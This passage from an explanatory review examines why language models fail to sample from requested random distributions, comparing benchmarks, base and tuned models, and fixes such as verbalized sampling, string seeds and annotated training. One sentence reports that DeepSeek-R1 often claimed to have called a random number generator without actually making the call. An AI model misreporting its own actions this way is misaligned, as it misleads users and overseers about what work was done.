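| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% |

The median pass rate was 7 percent, or one distribution out of 15, when the models wrote all the values in one reply. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed every distribution. Llama-4-Scout passed only the biased coin, which it had failed when it wrote all the values in one reply.

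The results differ because a model that has written too many 1s in a list can add more 0s to compensate. It could get the totals right without any randomness by repeating the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which is exactly 70 percent 1s. A test that ignores the order of the values would accept this list. The method doesn't work across separate requests, because each request starts at the beginning of the pattern and returns a 1.

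When each request is separate and the model writes no reasoning, all the variation has to come from the decoder, so the model can match the biased coin only if it gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.7. Eight of the 11 models missed that target by between 0.27 and 0.32. A model that always answered 1 would miss by about 0.3, so these eight apparently answered 1 nearly every time. That would be sensible if the user had asked them to predict a single toss.

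Zhao and colleagues describe the advantage of a single reply as self-correction. But in the two models they followed to 2,000 values, longer lists eventually matched the bell curve less well as errors accumulated. They report that the mismatch also grew with the number of separate requests. Separate requests share no history, though, so making more of them should only measure the same mismatch more precisely. That growth seems more likely to come from chance or a change in the service.

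Models that fail to randomise may still understand the distribution. Gu and colleagues found that models often described a distribution correctly in their reasoning and then sampled from it badly. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters lacked a source of randomness they could direct, but when the researchers supplied a random number between 0 and 1, they could convert it into a valid draw from a bell curve.

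### Does a base model randomise at all?

A base model's probabilities are forecasts. When it gives each number from 1 to 10 a similar probability, it may have little evidence about which one the writer will choose. A weather forecaster's 70 percent chance of rain also expresses uncertainty, and it doesn't affect whether it rains. But the decoder samples from the model's forecast, so the model's uncertainty about the writer produces variation in the answers.

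A single request for a uniform draw can't distinguish a model that equalises its probabilities in response to the request from one that is merely uncertain about the next token, because both would produce the same numbers. The difference should appear when the request changes. A model that can randomise on request would move to 70 percent heads when asked to, and its probabilities would stay the same when only irrelevant wording changed.

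Tuned models also fail the second of these tests. Gu and colleagues asked them to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, and the models favoured "up". When the prompt listed "up" and "down" first, they favoured "left" and "right" instead, though the order of the list shouldn't affect an even choice. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with base models, which might also be sensitive to order.

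In principle, pretraining could teach a model to match a requested distribution. Suppose the training text contained many accurate records of flips of a coin described as landing heads 70 percent of the time. Pretraining favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so the model would learn to use the number in the description, and sampling from its predictions would simulate the coin correctly.

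Records of real coin flips seem to be rare in training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents each from C4 and Wikipedia, two common sources of training text, and found no sequences of ten or more flips. About 115,000 documents from a statistics forum contained only 13 genuine examples. Random outcomes also appear in other forms, such as program output, and a model could learn from those. But a base model asked for a coin flip is probably imitating people who make up a result much more often than people who report a real one.

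Few studies have directly tested whether base models can sample from a requested distribution. The best evidence comes from *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), which compared three small base models with their tuned versions on 398 problems. One problem asks for a draw from a named distribution, another for the number of faulty components in an inspection, and others for the output of a short program that uses random numbers. Most of the target distributions are not uniform. The researchers made 100 separate requests per problem and compared the answers with 10,000 correct draws.

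The pass mark is lenient. For a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, a model would pass with anything from about 48 to 92 heads in 100 tosses, so even a fair coin would pass more often than not. Yet the base models passed only 11 to 18 percent of the problems.

It is less clear whether the tuned versions did better. Abaskohi and colleagues write that tuning slightly improved the pass rate in all three models. But the scores they give elsewhere for the tuned models on the same types of problem imply that two of the three got worse.

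| Model | Base | Tuned, if tuning helped as stated | Tuned, calculated from scores by problem type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.6% | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.3% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 17.8% | 19.1% | 18.8% |

Subtracting the reported change for the Qwen model, instead of adding it, gives exactly the calculated score, so the researchers may have reversed the sign. Subtraction would also give the tuned Llama model 2.8 percent, the score it has in another of their comparisons. The base versions therefore probably did better in two cases and slightly worse in the third. Whether the changes are added or subtracted, all of these models failed at least 80 percent of the problems.

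Two examples from the Llama model show that a flatter distribution can help with one target but not another. On a problem about the total of several unequal chances, the base model covered the possible totals more broadly than the tuned version, which concentrated on low values. On another problem, neither version reproduced the correct distribution, which was U-shaped, with most of the probability near the ends of the range. Abaskohi and colleagues found the same patterns in the models' probabilities as in their samples, so the decoder did not cause them.

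All three base models are small, and larger ones might understand the requests better. Some larger tuned models scored higher. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, passed about 33 percent of the full set of 448 problems, and GPT-4o passed 24 percent. A tuned model can therefore match some requested distributions better than these small base models do. But GPT-5.4 passed only 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 5 percent, so general ability doesn't guarantee good sampling.

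None of these studies reports the simplest comparison, which is to ask a base model and its tuned version to simulate coin flips with several different probabilities of heads. If the base model's share of heads stayed near 50 percent whatever the request, its outputs would be varied, but it would not be adjusting their distribution to match the request. If the share rose from 30 to 50 to 70 percent as requested, the model would have an ability that the number experiments can't detect. Repeating the test after each stage of training would show whether post-training removes that ability.

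## What restores the spread, and where does its loss matter?

A simple way to get random numbers is to have an ordinary program draw them. Variety is harder to restore in tasks like story writing, where nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. Researchers have tried new prompts and new kinds of training for these tasks. Whether restoring variety is worth the effort depends on the task, since many users want one good answer rather than a varied set.

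### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature flattens a distribution without retraining, but the tuned gemma-3-4b would need a very high temperature. On the range 1 to 30, it gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. If the other 29 numbers shared the rest equally, 17 would be about 72,000 times as likely as each of them. Temperature divides the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is 11.2, so reducing the ratio to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of 11.2 / ln 2, or about 16.

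At that temperature the model would hardly ever answer with a number. Suppose each number is a single token and the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each with a probability of one in a trillion. At a temperature of 1, one of these other tokens appears about once in ten million replies. At 16, each of them is more than a third as likely as an ordinary number, and together they are more than a thousand times as likely as the 30 numbers combined.

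Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found preferences of similar strength in GPT-4o. When they asked it to choose answers with stated probabilities, the logits of its two most likely tokens differed by 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. At 2, the less likely answer would appear only about once in 1,100 replies.

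In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between variety and validity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. They asked it for strings of two, three or four random digits and calculated the probability of every valid string at different temperatures. Raising the temperature made rare strings more likely, but the probability of invalid output rose even faster. The trade-off was worse for longer strings because the losses at each digit multiply.

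A filter such as top-k could remove the stray tokens if every valid token ranked above them and the cutoff fell just after the last valid one. To test this, the researchers gave a filter the correct number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this filter produced an even spread with no invalid answers. Ordinary filters did worse because, without that number, they can only approximate the cutoff. On random digits, even the filter with the correct number did not easily reach high diversity, which suggests that some stray tokens ranked above valid ones.

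### Masking and external generators

Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can remove the invalid answers and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Ansari recommends sampling from this renormalised distribution, or using an external generator if the probabilities are hidden. Renormalising alone prevents invalid replies but leaves the bias in place. Ansari calculated every distance from uniform after this step, so 0.9996 is already the probability of 17 among valid answers, and the user would still almost always get 17.

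Removing the bias means ignoring the model's preferences among the valid answers. *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature* (Parhar, 2025) proposed doing this with an infinite temperature, which makes all tokens equally likely. Its example used Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that has a single token for each integer from 1 to 20. Parhar first excluded all other tokens. Otherwise, the decoder would return a random token from the whole vocabulary.

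This trick fails when some answers take more tokens than others. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time, and at each step the decoder chooses evenly among the tokens that could still lead to a number from 1 to 30. There are nine possible first digits, and the model has to stop after a 7, so 7 comes up one time in 9. After a 1 it can stop or add any of ten digits, so 17 comes up one time in 99. To make all 30 numbers equally likely, the decoder has to give equal weight to whole numbers instead of tokens.

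At that point the model contributes nothing to the choice, and an ordinary random number generator does the same job. Ansari applied the same analysis to two such generators, with 200,000 draws each, and measured distances from uniform of 0.004 and 0.009. The most uniform model in the main results, the base version of OLMo-2-7B, had a distance of 0.063.

An assistant that can run code can call a random number generator, but it may claim to have done so without making the call, as DeepSeek-R1 often did. A developer can more safely draw the number in code and put it in the prompt. The same approach can vary longer texts by drawing from a list of settings or topics, although the model may still treat each topic in much the same way.

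### Asking for many answers at once

Rewording a request for a single answer does very little to restore the spread. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw from a stated distribution, including giving examples, naming the model's bias and telling it to reason step by step. Averaged over five distributions, the distance from the target was 0.52 for the plain request and at least 0.43 for every other wording. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100 and told the model not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of replies.

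They then asked the model to describe the distribution in a single reply, either by listing example draws or stating the probability of each answer. Both methods came within 0.03 of the target on average. Like the models Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o could describe a distribution accurately but not sample from it.

*Verbalized Sampling* turns this difference into a method. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, rather than for one joke, and repeats the request until there are enough. This should add variety because even the most likely list of five contains several different jokes, whereas the most likely single joke is always the same. The researchers expect that asking for probabilities will bring the list closer to the variety the model learned in pretraining. They keep each list short because quality falls when the model writes too many answers at once.

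In creative writing, the method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as output from direct requests, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings improved by 25.7 percent, and more capable models tended to benefit more. Users can also get less typical answers by asking for ones below a chosen probability. For a random number, though, a program still has to draw from the list, because the bias returns if the model does the choosing.

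It's less clear that the probabilities themselves help. In Jang and colleagues' test, a plain list of examples did just as well. That test favoured both methods, because the prompt already stated the distribution and the model only had to reproduce it. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that on open-ended questions, asking for all the answers in one plain list produced more diversity than asking for one or two per reply. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may therefore come from asking for several answers in one reply.

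Long lists work especially well when the valid answers are few and well known. Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models questions such as "Output a random country in North America", and the best model's 50 answers covered 96.9 percent of the valid ones on average. A program could remove the duplicates from such a list and pick one of the remaining answers with equal probability.

On open-ended questions, using several models also helped, because different models did best on different questions. Liu and colleagues scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On a collection of real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8 percent. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0 percent, but that requires running and scoring all 18 models. Using a small classifier to predict the best model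 from the request alone raised the score to 26.3 percent.

### Computing a choice from a random string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a prompting method that lets a model make random choices one at a time without an external generator. The model first writes a random string, then calculates its answer from that string, often by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

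For example, the characters of "kQ7z" have the standard codes 107, 81, 55 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing 365 by 30 leaves a remainder of 5, so the model could choose the sixth number from 1 to 30. For a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, it could divide 365 by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is below 7. The remainder is 5, so it would answer heads.

The string can be somewhat predictable and still give a nearly fair result, because the sum mixes the uncertainty in all its characters. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for the simplest case, in which the characters are independent and the number of options M is prime. If dᵢ is the distance from uniform of the i-th character's remainder, the distance D of the final choice satisfies

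D ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

Suppose there are 11 options and each character's distribution is 0.25 from uniform. Every extra character then halves the bound, which falls to about 0.0015 with ten characters. If each distribution were more than 0.5 from uniform, extra characters would raise the bound, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The randomness still comes from the decoder, so the method fails with greedy decoding.

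Misaki and Akiba compared how often five models gave each answer with the requested probabilities. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions match. The table shows this divergence multiplied by 1,000. On this scale, a model that always gave the likelier answer to a 70/30 choice would score 117, and one that missed the split by 13 percentage points would score about 10.

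| Model | Two options, uneven: plain | With string | Three options, even: plain | With string | Nine options, uneven: plain | With string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 | 136 | 15 | 297 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 61 | 7 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 67 | 10 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 | 105 | 2 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 | 106 | 5 | 138 | 18 |

The string improved every result in the table. On an even choice between two options, it helped four of the models, while QwQ-32B's score rose from 2.4 to 3.4, a change well within the variation between runs.

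These results conflict with Jang and colleagues' claim that working through a sampling algorithm can't solve the problem. They had GPT-4o begin by naming a random number, and the average distance from the target fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. But a model that keeps choosing the same number gives the algorithm the same starting point every time. Generating a string involves many smaller choices, and GPT-4o improved greatly when it used a string instead.

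The method makes replies longer, and it depends on the model doing the arithmetic correctly. Misaki and Akiba found that accuracy improved with longer reasoning. *String Seed of Thought*, a summary from their company, Sakana AI, reports that reasoning models came close to true random sampling. It also reports that the method beat other approaches in all six categories of NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended requests, without lowering quality. Those tasks have no fixed list of options, so the formula above doesn't cover how the string should shape a story, and the model has to decide that for itself.

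### Fine-tuning on the target distribution

Fine-tuning can also restore the spread if the training examples have it. Skobelev and colleagues took four small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers to the same question from one model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, in three of the four models. With enough examples, the typical ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. The same approach worked on programming solutions, including for models that had started out too varied.

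A small dataset can leave a model too concentrated even if its errors cancel out on average. Suppose two models learn a fair coin from different small samples, and one gives heads a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. Their average is right, but two tosses from either model match 52 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Errors that don't cancel can make the model more or less concentrated, depending on where it started.

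Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance of two draws from the model matching differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the target is a fair choice among ten numbers, its chance of a match is 0.1. With a divergence of 0.01 nats, the model's chance is at most 0.2, so by this measure it is at least as varied as a fair choice among five numbers. Having the same variety as the target doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answers.

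The method's main drawback is that it needs many real examples from the distribution the model should reproduce. A program can generate enough examples for random numbers, but that program could also answer the request itself. The method is more useful for survey answers, where real responses exist and no simple formula describes them.

Using the base model avoids the narrowing but only partly solves the problem, because base models also miss the target distribution. Jang and colleagues asked three base models and their tuned versions to sample from five stated distributions. The base models' samples were about 0.2 from the target on average, and the tuned versions' were between 0.34 and 0.54. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

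These averages don't show that the base models adjusted their answers to the request. The Llama 3.1 base model missed a fair coin by 0.05 and a 70/30 choice by 0.15, and it would have missed by the same amounts if it had split its answers 55/45 both times.

### Keeping the base model's variety through post-training

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed the training itself. They wanted post-training to teach a model how to write a good response without narrowing what it writes about. Their method works in three steps:

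- During pretraining, another model labels each passage with tags such as its topic, location and characters, and the new model learns to write the tags before the passage.
- During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the training loss ignores them, so the model isn't directly trained to copy the narrow range of tags in the examples.
- When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them, and the software removes the tags.

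The researchers tested this on stories that began with "Once upon a time". They had a judge model label each story's main character, location, genre and five other features, then averaged the entropy of the labels.

| Model size | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
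| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues emphasise the 85 percent, the best of the three results. The gain came with little loss of accuracy. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the two kinds of tuned model differed by an average of no more than 1.4 percentage points at any model size.

The method is hard to add to an existing model, however, because it has to begin in pretraining. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added tags only during SFT, and also when a fully trained model left the tags out of its replies. In the second case, the largest model's score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, so every reply needs the extra tokens. The largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters, and none was trained past SFT, so the experiments don't show whether the variety would survive DPO or RLHF.

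### Where the narrowing causes problems

Some researchers replace survey respondents with a chat model, asking it to answer as each of many people they describe. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 descriptions. The average distance between the model's answer distributions and those of the real respondents was 0.46. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times with the same description, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases. Answers from real people who share an age, income and political party usually vary more.

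Descriptions that matched the actual respondents did not help. Asking GPT-4o once how the whole population would answer worked much better, reducing the distance to 0.22. For studies that need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues had a program vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the distance to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had no effect. Even the best of these methods misplaced more than a fifth of the answers, and researchers studying a population without survey data could not measure the error.

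Developers also use models to write training data, so repetition can pass from one model to the next. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that 59 percent of the stories in one dataset written by GPT-4 began with "Once upon a time", and that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Repeated character names are a similar problem. Springer and colleagues found that tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote less varied stories than their base models, but the published averages combine names with seven other features, so they don't show how often names recurred.

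Springer and colleagues also showed how narrow data affects the next model by training models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's own stories followed the variety in its training data. Tagging made this link much weaker.

Favourite answers also matter when people use a chat model to settle an arbitrary choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a fair coin, it answered heads 85 percent of the time, so a person who always called tails would usually lose. Ansari tested only numbers, but suggests that similar habits could distort the assignment of items to experimental conditions or the choice between equally good candidates. If an auditor asked the tuned gemma-3-4b which of 30 invoices to check, it would almost always choose number 17. Anyone who knew this could hide a false invoice under another number,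 much as the opponents in West and Potts's games exploited predictable moves.

Passwords are riskier still, because an attacker who guesses which model wrote one can ask the same model for thousands more and try the most common ones first. The digit experiments are roughly comparable, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues included a four-digit PIN among the strings they requested. In Olmo 3, a few three-digit strings were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest.

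Their theory suggests how much security a PIN could lose. It assumes that valid digits rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next. As the share of invalid output approaches zero, the model's PINs can be no more varied than a fair choice among 625 of the 10,000 possible PINs. Real distributions need not follow this pattern, and longer passwords with letters may behave differently. A password manager avoids the problem by using a proper random generator.

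### When one good answer is better

Many requests have a best answer, as commenters on janus's post pointed out, and for those requests variety is a fault. On one programming test of Olmo 3, more than 90 percent of the lost variety came from removing errors. In Springer and colleagues' study, stories from the base models were more varied than those from the tuned models, but many of the base models' stories were poor or off topic.

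A measure that rewards variety can favour a weaker model. The best single model on Liu and colleagues' collection of user requests was a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, one of the smallest of the 18. It gave an average of 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 27.8 for a model chosen at random, but their average quality was 3.0 rather than 3.7. It might suit someone who wants to look through 50 ideas, but anyone reading only one answer would usually get a better one from another model.
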